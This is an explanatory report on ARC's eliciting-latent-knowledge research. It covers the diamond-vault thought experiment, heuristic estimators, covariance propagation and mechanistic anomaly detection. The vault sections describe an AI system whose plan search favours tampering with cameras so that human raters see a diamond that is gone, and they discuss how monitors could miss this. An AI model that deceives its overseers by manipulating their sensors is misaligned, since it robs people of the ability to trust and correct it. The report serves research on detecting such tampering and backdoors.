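# Explaining a predictor by its internal coherence or by observed real-world features

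## What a predictor is and the two ways to explain it

A predictor is a trained model that assigns probabilities to observations. For example, an image predictor assigns probabilities to the next frames from a camera given the last hour of footage, and a language model assigns probabilities to the next word given the start of a sentence. Engineers start with a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and run a training procedure that changes them little by little so that the model assigns more probability to what past records contain. The resulting model often predicts very well, although nobody designed the rules it uses.

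A model's prediction can be explained in two ways. An internal explanation cites the model's own weights, internal states and other predictions. An external explanation cites facts outside the model that its outputs follow, such as when a model forecasts rain because a front is coming in. For a good predictor in ordinary conditions, both explanations are usually available and are easy to confuse. When something produces the usual observations without the usual cause, the internal explanation still holds but the usual external one does not.

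The trouble starts with how training works. Records hold observations, and the procedure scores the model on observations alone. The world state, meaning the actual facts that produce the observations whether or not anyone records them, never enters the score. An ideal predictor would still reason about the world state, because that is the best route to good predictions. For each possible state s it would multiply the probability of s by the probability that s leads to the observation o, and add up the products:

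P(o) = Σ P(s) × P(o | s)

Only the sum leaves the model. Two accounts of s that yield the same sum earn the same score.

### The vault

The standard example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making machine-learning systems safe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators, so a machine-learning system does it. The core of this system is a predictor, which takes the camera's observations so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the system takes those actions. People rate the predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video this model rates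 highest.

No step in this loop checks the diamond itself. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the raters can judge them only by the predicted video. One sequence might trap the thief, another might swap the diamond for a fake, and a third might leave a picture hanging in front of the lens, but the video would show a diamond on its pedestal in all three cases. Because the search selects sequences that rate well, it will end up with tampering whenever tampering is the easier way to produce a good video.

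Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install more cameras and have them watch each other, but they don't rely on this for two reasons. A capable enough system might find a plan that defeats all the cameras at once. They also think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. How much the first reason matters depends on one's standards. ARC looks for methods that work even in the worst case, but a few extra cameras might be enough for a system with a modest range of plans.

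The predictor's accuracy keeps the example from being hopeless. To predict correctly that a tampered camera will show a diamond, the model has to take account of the tampering somehow. Christiano and colleagues work this out for a predictor that runs on a Bayes net, a graph of variables whose arrows mark which variable depends on which. If such a model predicts a diamond on camera because a robber is going to tamper with the camera, the tampering has to show up in the probabilities it computes for the other variables. They grant that real networks are messier and might reach the right image by some shortcut. Still, the owner can now ask specifically whether the model predicts a diamond on camera because the diamond will stay or because something will make it appear to stay.

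### Two contrasts from ARC's 2022 post

Christiano returned to the vault example a year later in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (paulfchristiano, 2022), a post about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. He begins with how peculiar the prediction is. An image of a diamond is a pattern of millions of pixels. Several cameras show consistent views from different angles, and the diamond keeps its position and appearance from frame to frame. A computation with no structure would almost never produce such images, so there must be some explanation of why this computation does.

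Christiano offers two explanations for the pattern in the model's predictions. The "teleological" explanation is that training fitted the model to reality, where the camera images have this pattern. For the "mechanistic" explanation, one ignores where the model came from, treats it as a set of weights, and explains why this computation produces the pattern on this range of inputs. Christiano argues that the model's history can be set aside because the weights "screen off" the training process. Once the weights are fixed, how they arose makes no further difference to the output, so a model with the same weights assembled by accident would predict the same images.

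The mechanistic explanation varies from model to model. A very simple predictor might represent the diamond as a basic object whose properties are assumed to stay constant. A more elaborate predictor might contain a detailed physics, in which the image stays steady because photons bounce off a stable arrangement of atoms. The teleological explanation is the same for both.

The weak point of the teleological explanation is the word "reality", because training fits the model to what the cameras recorded. If a thief holds up a picture one night, a well-trained predictor will predict the image of that picture, and its training explains this success as well as it explains success on an ordinary night. So the teleological explanation gives a reason to trust the predicted images, at least for inputs like those in training, but not to conclude that a diamond is actually there.

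Ramana Kumar, commenting under Christiano's post, drew a contrast that lies close to this one but is not quite the same. He imagined two explanations of why the model predicts an undisturbed diamond on the training data, and gave them Greek letters:

- ɸ is the explanation that there was a diamond in the vault, that the cameras were working, and that the predictor is a straightforward one with a roughly human picture of the world. It is vague about how the predictor works.
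- π traces how circuits in the weights turn this range of inputs into outputs with the observed pattern. It is detailed about the predictor and, in Kumar's word, "glib" about real diamonds.

In this report's terms, ɸ is an external explanation and π is an internal one. Christiano's teleological explanation is based on the model's history, which is the same whatever happens tonight. Kumar's ɸ is instead based on the state of the vault and the cameras, so it is false on a night when the cameras show a picture. This makes ɸ the explanation the owner cares about.

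Kumar worried that π might still hold when ɸ fails. π may involve something that looks like object permanence, the principle that things stay put when nothing moves them, but is only a group of circuits that behaves that way on the training inputs. Or π may involve a diamond-like concept that people would reject if they understood it. In either case, π could still explain the prediction well on some new input even though the diamond is gone, and anyone who checked for "the normal reason" by checking π would wrongly conclude that the diamond was there. Christiano doubted that this can happen. Much of their dispute depends on what ARC means by an explanation. ARC means a heuristic argument, which is a step-by-step estimate that treats quantities as independent until there is a reason to think otherwise.

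### Coherence, mechanism and truth

Coherence, which is agreement among a model's own answers, is one of three properties that are easy to confuse. For example, three models might each give a probability for the statement "the diamond is in the vault" and another for its negation.

| | Statement | Negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
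| Model C | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.15 |

Models A and B are coherent and model C is not. If the diamond is in fact there, model B is badly wrong, and model C, though incoherent, has the best answer to the first question. Truth depends on how an answer relates to the world state, so adding up a model's answers can't measure it. An incorrect sum shows that at least one of the two numbers is wrong, but a correct sum doesn't show that either is right, since both A and B pass.

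The mechanism is whatever in the model produces the answers, and different mechanisms can produce the same coherence. One test case that Christiano proposes for language models is a text in which a person answers a question consistently when it comes up twice in different forms. The model may have recognised that the question is the same, or it may have given the same answer by coincidence. In a comment, he gives a more troubling example, in which coherent answers might follow from the logical structure of the world on the training data but from "a desire to avoid looking incoherent" on some later input, and the transcripts could be equally coherent in both cases.

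When a model predicts images, we also need to distinguish true predictions about the image from true statements about the scene. On the night of the picture, the prediction "the camera will show a diamond" is correct, but the statement "there is a diamond in the vault" is false. A long record of accurate forecasts is evidence about what the camera will show, but it may not be evidence about what is in the vault.

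### Faithfulness

Researchers call an explanation of a model faithful when it fits the model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two senses of the word. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the steps inside the model. The formal definition of explanatory faithfulness compares intermediate activations, the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. An explanation E is explanatorily faithful to a model M over a range of data D to the extent that, for inputs from D, the activations E gives at each layer closely match those of M.

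Two programs can add up the whole numbers from 1 to 4 in different ways. One keeps a running total (1, 3, 6, 10), and the other multiplies 4 by 5 and halves the result to get 10. Someone who explains the second program as a running total will be right about its output, whichever number it adds up to, but wrong about how it computes that output. In the vault example, someone might similarly propose that the predictor keeps track of a stable object when it only copies the last frame forward. On quiet nights, both methods predict a diamond in frame after frame.

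Kumar's ɸ can be faithful only in the behavioural sense, because it has no steps to compare with the model's. π aims at explanatory faithfulness, but the definition of explanatory faithfulness has two limits that matter for the vault. It holds over a range of data, so a good match on ordinary nights doesn't guarantee a match on strange ones. It also compares an explanation only with a model, so an explanation can match every activation without showing what the activations correspond to outside the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address this second limit by saying that a pattern of activations represents something when it corresponds suitably to features of the input data, and hence to features of the external world. But the second correspondence doesn't follow from the first if the camera has been tampered with, because the input data are images, and a pattern can reliably correspond to images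 of the diamond even when the pedestal is empty.

### Two cameras and one hidden cause

A small calculation brings out how much the outputs leave open. Suppose the diamond is in the vault with probability 0.9; perhaps the owner takes it out one night in ten. Two cameras look at the pedestal. Each shows a diamond with probability 0.95 if the diamond is present and 0.05 if it is absent, and given the state of the vault their errors are independent. The chance that any one camera shows a diamond is

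0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

and the chance that both do is

0.9 × 0.95² + 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.8125.

If the cameras had nothing to do with one another, both would show a diamond with probability 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.7396. The full set of predictions looks like this:

| What the cameras show | Predicted probability | If the cameras were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond on both | 0.8125 | 0.7396 |
| Diamond on the first only | 0.0475 | 0.1204 |
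| Diamond on the second only | 0.0475 | 0.1204 |
| Diamond on neither | 0.0925 | 0.0196 |

The cameras agree far more often than they would if they were independent, and the hidden cause, whether the diamond is present, explains all of the excess. If p is the probability that the diamond is present, and a and b are the probabilities that a camera shows one when it is present and when it is absent, then the probability that both cameras show a diamond exceeds its value under independence by p(1 − p)(a − b)². Here the excess is 0.09 × 0.81 = 0.0729, the difference between the actual probability of 0.8125 and the 0.7396 expected under independence. The excess is zero if the diamond is certain to be present or if the cameras do not respond to it.

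One can also run the calculation backwards. The probability that the diamond is present rises to 0.9997 when both cameras show a diamond, falls to about 0.024 when neither does, and stays at 0.9 when they disagree. The camera images therefore look like very strong evidence about the vault.

Every number in the table stays the same if "diamond present" is replaced throughout with "picture held before both cameras". The picture is up with probability 0.9, and each camera shows a diamond with probability 0.95 if the picture is up and 0.05 if it is not. The 0.9997 is also unchanged, but it is now the probability of a picture. A network that carried out this calculation would have a hidden quantity that jumps when both cameras agree, but nothing in the weights would name that quantity. A mix of the two explanations also gives the same predictions, for example if the diamond is there with probability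 0.6, a picture with probability 0.3, and neither with probability 0.1.

The agreement between the cameras rules out independent pictures. If each camera had its own picture, put up independently of the other with probability 0.9, each would show a diamond with probability 0.86, but both would do so with probability only 0.7396. So we can infer from the predictions that the images have a common cause, but not what it is. Most people would reasonably reject a picture as the cause, since people don't hang pictures in front of security cameras nine nights out of ten, but that reasoning relies on knowledge about vaults from outside the predictor.

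Adding a different kind of sensor would rule out some of the ways to produce the same readings. One of the toy worlds in Christiano's 2022 post has two cameras that record colour and a pressure plate under the diamond that measures weight. A flat picture would not produce the right weight reading. Diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and an object of the right weight on the plate would produce the right readings on all three sensors.

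Christiano's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) gives an example similar to the two cameras. The game of life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and a glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across it. In the example, scientists see only the reports of two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of timesteps. B fires 100 steps after A on 0.01% of timesteps, a hundred times the 0.0001% expected if the two were independent. The scientists infer that something travels from A to B and call it a glider, without knowing that it consists of five cells. Christiano adds that the grid could also contain a machine built to convince the scientists that a glider is present, at least if the sensors are themselves made of cells, but that such a machine would account for a vanishingly small part of the correlation.

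Christiano has not claimed to have closed this gap. He named it as the main philosophically tangled part of the programme when answering a question under *Returning to ARC* (2026), the post announcing that he was again leading the organisation. He would like to be able to define the presence of a diamond as the property that causes certain observable regularities. He has some thoughts on why that should work, but called them "far from a complete story". In the two-camera example, the definition picks out the diamond only if the diamond caused the regularities, so the source of the records matters a great deal.

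### Records from a period without tampering

Suppose guards watch the vault for 10,000 nights and confirm that nobody touches the cameras. On average, both cameras will show a diamond on 8,125 of those nights, only one will on 950, and neither will on 925. Because there were no pictures, we can rule out the idea that the common cause was a picture all along. But the hidden quantity could still be either "diamond present" or the wider "diamond present, or picture held before both cameras". Without any pictures, these two readings are true on exactly the same nights, so every record is equally probable under both. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore 1, and would still be 1 after another million nights of the same kind. This holds even if the guards open the vault every evening and write down whether the diamond is inside. Christiano and colleagues meet the same obstacle in training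 a second model to answer questions about the vault from human answers.

The readings part company on the first night when the diamond is gone and a picture is up. Consider three predictors that could have come out of training on the guards' records:

- One has a hidden quantity that responds to the diamond alone. On the night of the picture it gives each camera a 0.05 chance of showing a diamond, and it is wrong.
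- One has a hidden quantity that responds to a diamond or a picture without distinction. It predicts the images correctly, and that quantity is no help in finding out whether the diamond is still there.
- One has two hidden quantities, one for the diamond and one for the picture, and either is enough to make it predict a diamond on camera. It also predicts the images correctly, and its internal states differ between an ordinary night and the night of the picture.

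All three predictors give the same predictions on the 10,000 records. The predictor with the merged quantity and the predictor with two quantities also agree on the night of the picture, so testing their outputs there can't distinguish them either. They differ in their weights. If the weights contain two routes to a diamond image, the guards' records are useful, because the route used during the untampered period must be the one that corresponds to the actual diamond. Christiano's 2022 proposal is therefore to find the reason the diamond appears in data without tampering, then check whether the same reason applies to a new input. This requires a way to extract that reason from the weights.

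## Deriving the predictions from the model's weights

ARC hopes to derive the model's predictions from its weights, and so explain why it so often predicts a diamond on camera. Training affects the predictions only through the weights, so the weights and a description of the inputs are in principle enough to find the explanation.

Christiano does not expect anyone to prove such a thing about a complicated predictor. Running the model on thousands of inputs would show how often it predicts a diamond, but not why. ARC therefore turns to heuristic arguments, which are meant to explain why a result holds, as a proof does, but don't guarantee that it holds.

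### Arguments that may turn out wrong

Mathematicians have long reasoned this way. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses the example of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Nobody can calculate exactly how often x and x + 2 are both prime. But if we treat the two events as independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get 1/ln²N, which gives about N/ln²N pairs of twin primes below N. This number grows without limit as N increases, which suggests there are infinitely many twin primes, although nobody has proved it.

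The same reasoning fails badly for primes one apart. It again predicts infinitely many pairs, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. This rules out the estimate. The known corrections for twin primes are much smaller, together raising the estimate by about 30%. For example, if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime.

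The rule behind both estimates is the presumption of independence. If we know the averages of two quantities X and Y but have no information about how they are related, we estimate the average of their product as

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

and change the estimate if we later find a connection. The probabilities that come out of such an argument don't include the chance that someone will find one. The argument about primes one apart gave probability 1 to a false conclusion.

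### An estimator that takes arguments

ARC would like a program, called a heuristic estimator, to do this kind of reasoning. The estimator G takes a mathematical expression Y and an argument π, and returns G(Y | π), its best guess at Y given π. It resembles a proof checker, which takes a statement and a proposed proof and decides whether the proof is valid. Neither program comes up with its own arguments. But a proof checker can't settle whether a statement is true until someone supplies a valid proof, while the estimator always returns a number and revises it as it receives more arguments.

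Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, illustrate this with square roots. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Before any calculation, each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimator should count it as 4.5. Each argument is a calculation of one digit.

| Digits worked out so far | Estimate of Y |
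|---|---|
| None | 20 × 4.5 = 90 |
| √101 (digit 5) | 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5 |
| √101 and √102 (digits 5 and 4) | 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90 |
| All twenty | 78, the exact answer |

In the 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. It should get constants right, and its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates. If someone proves that Y is at least 0, some argument should keep the estimate of Y at 0 or above. Adding irrelevant arguments, repeating arguments or changing their order should not affect the estimate. The estimator should presume independence until an argument gives a reason not to. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

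They don't require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because a valid argument can make it worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the initial estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. Someone could mislead the estimator by selecting arguments like this.

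The 2024 paper adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One version of this requirement is called iterated estimation. If Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a part of it, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the square-root example, the estimate after working out the first digit will be 85.5 plus that digit. The digit could be anything from 0 to 9, so the best advance guess at the new estimate is the current estimate, 90. A stronger requirement, error orthogonality, is that the estimator's error on Y should also be uncorrelated with its estimates of other quantities from the same arguments. If the error were correlated with one of those estimates, the estimator could improve its guess at Y by adding a multiple of that estimate.

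Both requirements involve the estimator's guesses about its own output, so a program could satisfy iterated estimation by treating such questions as a special case. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing both requirements with one that errors average out over a known range of problems. But even for products of normally distributed variables, they found that computing a linear estimator that meets this requirement exactly is #P-hard, so computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can do it. There is therefore no agreed definition of a good heuristic estimator, although particular problems have good estimators.

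### The two cameras again

The two-camera example shows how an argument changes an estimate. Each camera counts as 1 if it shows a diamond and 0 if it doesn't. With no information about how the cameras are related, the estimator treats them as independent and puts the probability that both show a diamond at 0.7396.

An argument π now points out that both cameras respond to the same hidden variable D, which is 1 if the diamond is present and 0 if it is absent. The estimator can then add the excess over independence, which is the covariance of the two cameras. It equals the variance of D (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09) multiplied by the effect of D on each camera (0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, counted twice):

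0.09 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0729.

The revised estimate is 0.7396 + 0.0729 = 0.8125, which is correct. An estimator that accounted for π and still returned 0.7396 could predict its own error.

If π showed only that the first camera responds to D, D's effect on the second camera would still count as zero, and so would the covariance. An argument therefore has to trace the connection all the way from one camera to the other.

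Christiano and colleagues give a similar example with a small logic circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of two intermediate gates is on. If we treat all the gates as independent, we estimate the probability of a 1 as 30/64, but the true probability is 2/8. The two gates share an input, so they differ less often than independent gates would.

### From two cameras to a network

Covariance propagation applies this kind of calculation to a whole network. It uses the averages and covariances of the inputs to calculate those of the first layer, then does the same for each later layer up to the output.

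Part of each step is exact. A layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, and a formula gives the resulting covariances. For example, if a unit adds the two camera signals, the variance of its total is 0.1204 + 0.1204 + 2 × 0.0729 = 0.3866. Ignoring the covariance would give only 0.2408.

The difficulty comes from the activation function, a nonlinear rule that the network applies to each total. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. After this step, averages and covariances no longer describe the numbers completely. Covariance propagation is an approximation that treats the numbers in each layer as jointly normal, so that averages and covariances are enough to describe them.

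Cumulant propagation is more accurate because it also tracks higher-order statistics. The first cumulants are the averages, and the second are the variances and covariances. The third and later ones measure how far a distribution departs from normal. A researcher chooses the highest order to track, K, and a higher K takes more computation. This raises the question of whether that computation would be better used to run the network.

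### Competing with random sampling

ARC has judged its estimators by this question since 2025. The standard comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, which states a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Suppose we can afford to run a network on 1/ε² random inputs. If we average the outputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that for every type of network there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation π, roughly no longer than the list of weights, such that the estimator:

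- takes no more time than the 1/ε² runs, apart from a constant factor;
- has a squared error no larger than that of sampling;
- is "mechanistic", which means that it deduces its estimate from the structure of the network.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an example of how a mechanistic estimate differs from sampling. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, we have a rough argument that its average output is 0, and we run it on 100 inputs and get 1 each time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would change its estimate only for the 100 inputs it has checked, out of 1,048,576, and return about 0.0001. If the network always outputs 1, there should be a structural reason, and the estimator can't raise its estimate to 1 until it has an argument that identifies that reason. The owner of the vault needs this kind of estimator because the camera's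 behaviour on 10,000 quiet nights is little evidence about a night unlike any of them.

The conjecture as first stated has a loophole, because π could just contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, called the context, and requiring the same π to work for randomly chosen contexts. There are usually too many contexts for π to contain an answer for each.

Knowing a model's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose a catastrophe happens exactly when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by sampling inputs at random would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each with about a million samples and multiply the results.

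ARC does not expect people to be able to read these explanations. An explanation could be as long as the network itself and just as hard to understand, provided the estimator can use it, so nobody could check by reading it whether it refers to a diamond. Most other researchers who study the insides of networks look for explanations that a person can follow.

### Results on random networks

The most complete results so far are for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They estimated each network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running any inputs through it. The networks had 2 to 12 hidden layers of 4 to 256 units each,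 and K ranged from 1 to 4. To find the correct averages, they ran each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) inputs.

They measured computation in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. At a width of 256, the best versions of their method did better than sampling by a factor of around 1,000 on networks with 2 hidden layers, and by a factor of around 10 to 100 with 4. Since sampling's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, sampling would need about 1,000 times the computation to match the method's accuracy on the 2-layer networks. With 8 hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

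Wu and colleagues also proved that for any fixed number of layers, their best algorithm beats sampling by a factor proportional to the width if the required error is small enough. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though they believe it can be extended. In the experiments with ReLU, the squared error fell roughly in proportion to 1/nᴷ for large widths n, as the theory predicts. With K = 3, for example, a network twice as wide would have about an eighth of the squared error.

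The method did especially well on rare events. The researchers changed the last step of the network so that it output 1 if a number exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output a small probability. With a budget comparable to 5,695 samples, sampling gives little information about events rarer than one in 5,695, and its estimates for them are worse than guessing zero. The method had a relative error under 30% even for probabilities a hundred times smaller, about one in 570,000. This matters for safety because a disaster may be too rare to turn up in any test.

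So far, the method reduces the amount of arithmetic but not the running time, because a small share of its operations takes up most of that time. Wu and colleagues expect better code to fix this. The Alignment Research Center has launched a contest with AIcrowd to improve on its algorithms for random MLPs.

A more serious limit is that these networks have random weights and have learned nothing, so they have no concept of a diamond, right or wrong. Wu and colleagues came closest to training in an experiment where a small network learned to copy a larger random one from their estimates instead of from samples. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates are reliable only for random weights and the small network's weights stop being random as it learns. So the results show that deriving a network's average output can take less compute than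 measuring it, but not yet that anyone can derive what a trained predictor does.

### Is it for the usual reason?

Christiano's proposal for the vault, mechanistic anomaly detection, assumes that such derivations will become possible. It works in four steps:

1. Collect trusted cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation π, in terms of the weights, of why the model so often predicts a diamond on camera in these cases.
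3. Take a new plan for which the model predicts a diamond on camera.
4. Look for a part of π that is enough to explain the trusted cases, within a small tolerance, but doesn't explain the new prediction. If there is one, flag the plan.

A plan passes only if every part of π that suffices for the trusted cases also covers the new one. Checking π as a whole would not be enough, because the model may have given tampering a small probability even if nobody tampered with the cameras in any trusted case. A full explanation of its predictions would then include tampering.

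Take the predictor with two hidden quantities, one for the diamond and one for a picture in front of the cameras. Suppose that on trusted nights it gives an average probability of 0.8125 to a diamond on both cameras, of which 0.8120 comes from the diamond and 0.0005 from the chance of a picture. With a tolerance of 0.001, the diamond alone explains the trusted cases. On the night of the picture, the model gives a probability of 0.95² = 0.9025 that both cameras show a diamond, but the part of the explanation that involves only the diamond gives 0.05² = 0.0025. The test flags the plan because that part fails to explain the new prediction. On an ordinary night, when the diamond is on its pedestal, the same part gives 0.9025 and the plan passes.

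The test depends heavily on what counts as a part of an explanation. If any set of cases could count, we could always leave out tonight, and the test would flag every plan. Christiano wants the choice to be more like picking terms out of a sum. Even then, the test can raise false alarms. Suppose the model has a thousand separate ways of predicting that objects stay put, each responsible for a thousandth of its trusted predictions, and the tolerance is also a thousandth. We could then drop any one of them, and the test would flag every ordinary night that depended on it. Christiano thinks this is manageable with a smaller tolerance, or with plans that rely on roughly the usual mix of reasons.

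Christiano considers it a more serious problem that the test can flag good plans because they are new. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the trusted cases, a clever trap that stops a robber is also an unusual reason for the diamond to appear on camera. He suggests using two different sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate. In the trusted cases their readings agree because both depend on the diamond, just as the covariance of the two cameras came from D. When a trap keeps the diamond safe, any explanation of the two readings has to include the diamond, which also explains why they agree. When a robber uses a picture and a decoy weight, the picture explains the image and the decoy explains the plate's reading, but the usual reason, the diamond, doesn't explain why they agree. A test that looks for unexplained agreement would therefore flag the robber's plan and let the trap through.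 Christiano set this idea aside until he had a clearer notion of explanation.

Christiano also proposed experiments that could be done without a full theory. In one, researchers train a model to do an ordinary task but also give it a backdoor, so that it responds unusually to certain secret inputs. A detector then has to recognise those inputs. This is a fair test because the model has two known mechanisms and the researchers know which one is at work. But a detector might pass by noticing unusual activations without explaining anything, and that would be little evidence for his proposal.

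There is still very little evidence for the proposal itself. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the work aside for now while it studies why models perform well in the first place.

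### When the model's concept only resembles ours

Kumar objected that the model's usual circuits might keep running when the diamond is gone, because its concept of a diamond was never quite the same as ours. Christiano replied that the test needs only one explanation that covers the trusted cases and not the new one, so it doesn't matter if some other explanation covers both. He was happy to assume that the model's concepts are as strange as possible.

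He also asked for a concrete example that specifies what is happening in the vault to make the diamond look undisturbed, and which circuits would predict both the ordinary images and the staged ones. If the model correctly predicts what a robber's picture will look like on camera, something in the model should respond to the robber. If it predicts the wrong image, Christiano is less worried, because further training can correct the error.

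Christiano's view is related to a more general guess about computation. In every case he knew of where a program can reach the same output by two clearly different mechanisms, there is an efficient way to tell which one it used. One example is a test for whether n is prime, which checks whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes for every x. Some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every x, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, but only by a kind of coincidence. A small change to the test detects them. Christiano asked for a counterexample, which would be a pair of mechanisms that no efficient method could tell apart.

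The test can still work on a predictor with a single merged quantity for "diamond or picture", although this predictor looks like a candidate for Kumar's scenario. Something in the network has to turn that quantity on. If some circuits do so when there is a diamond and others when there is a picture, an explanation can keep the diamond circuits and leave out the others.

The test fails if the same circuits handle both. Suppose the predictor only copies the last frame forward, and a thief put up the picture before the footage began. The predictor then predicts a diamond on camera in exactly the usual way, and the plan passes although the pedestal is empty. This failure is harder to produce when the plan under review includes the tampering, because the predictor has to compute how the tampering will change the image. So the proposal is most promising against tampering that the predictor predicts,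 and it offers little against a deception that was in place before the predictor received any input.

Christiano's claim allows for this failure. He proposes that if every small argument that explains the trusted behaviour also applies to the new input, then the model doesn't know that anything is wrong. The copying predictor doesn't know about the picture, so it isn't a counterexample to his claim, even though the owner has still lost the diamond.

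Another commenter called the approach unfalsifiable because of how it handles failures. A counterexample would be a case in which the model knows the diamond is unsafe but the usual explanation still applies. If knowing the diamond is unsafe already rules out the usual explanation, no such case can exist. The commenter suspected that Christiano had solved the problem by choosing a convenient definition of "know".

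Christiano answered that the plan could fail at many points. There may be no suitable notion of explanation, or no good way to decide whether an explanation applies to a given input. There may be too many partial explanations to avoid false alarms, or it may take too long to find any. He denied that his claim about knowledge is just a definition, but admitted that it's hard to assess without a clear account of heuristic arguments. He compared this to a three-step plan whose third step is hard to judge before anyone knows how the first went.

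This is a good answer for the method, because a detector that misses backdoors has failed whatever "know" means. It is less convincing for the claim, since a defender could always explain a miss by saying that the model didn't know. To prevent this, we could choose a separate sign of knowledge in advance. For example, we could ask the model to predict what a camera behind the picture would show. If it predicts an empty pedestal and the plan still passes, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

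### Trained networks and the return of training history

Christiano's proposal depends on finding explanations for trained networks, and ARC has changed how it plans to find them. It now wants to watch the training process and record structure as training adds it to the weights. This is compatible with the idea that the weights screen off training, because the weights determine what the model does but may not make it easy to find out why.

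The Alignment Research Center overview notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could, in a reasonable amount of time, learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, they would contain the reason for its predictions, but nobody could find it in practice by studying them. Someone who had watched the weights form might still know the reason.

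The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s version of the matching sampling principle for this approach is that every training procedure should have a second procedure that runs alongside it and builds up an explanation in about the same time. If finding the explanation took exactly as long as training, it would double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

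This version, too, remains a conjecture. By 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the final set of weights. Even for random networks, Wu and colleagues don't know whether an estimator can still match sampling as the number of layers grows. According to the 2026 overview, ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to describe structure and pass it to an estimator.

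Describing the inputs is another open problem. Wu and colleagues used normally distributed inputs, which a formula describes exactly, but nobody has a formula for what a security camera will see. ARC plans to learn about the inputs from samples and to reserve its stricter standard for the model. The overview argues that training has shaped the model to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, whereas nature has not been shaped this way. This is reasonable for the weather or the light in the vault, but less so for a thief, who is also outside the model and chooses what the camera sees to fool whoever is watching.

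## Finding what a model holds true by logical consistency

Researchers can check whether a trained model's answers agree with each other, even though they can't yet derive its predictions from its weights. They have applied this test to a model's outputs, to its internal states, and to sets of labels for a batch of questions. They hope to find correct answers even to questions where nobody can verify the answer directly, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault.

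### Betting against a forecaster

Suppose a model gives probability 0.6 to an event A and 0.5 to "not A", and will buy or sell tickets on each at those prices. A ticket pays 1 if its event happens. A bettor can make a certain profit by selling the model both tickets. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor takes in 1.1, pays 1 and gains 0.1.

A bettor can profit from incoherent probabilities for A and not-A without knowing anything about A. The same bet gains nothing against a coherent pair, such as 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9, so only someone who has learned something about A can profit if that pair is mistaken.

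Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this bet into a score. They measure a contradiction by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee in a market whose prices move with each trade. If the model gives p to a statement and q to its negation, that profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the guaranteed profit is about 0.01, which they chose as the threshold for failing a check. The same error gives a larger profit when the probabilities are near 0 and 1. For example, 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total that is off from 1 by 0.1, but they guarantee a profit of about 0.057.

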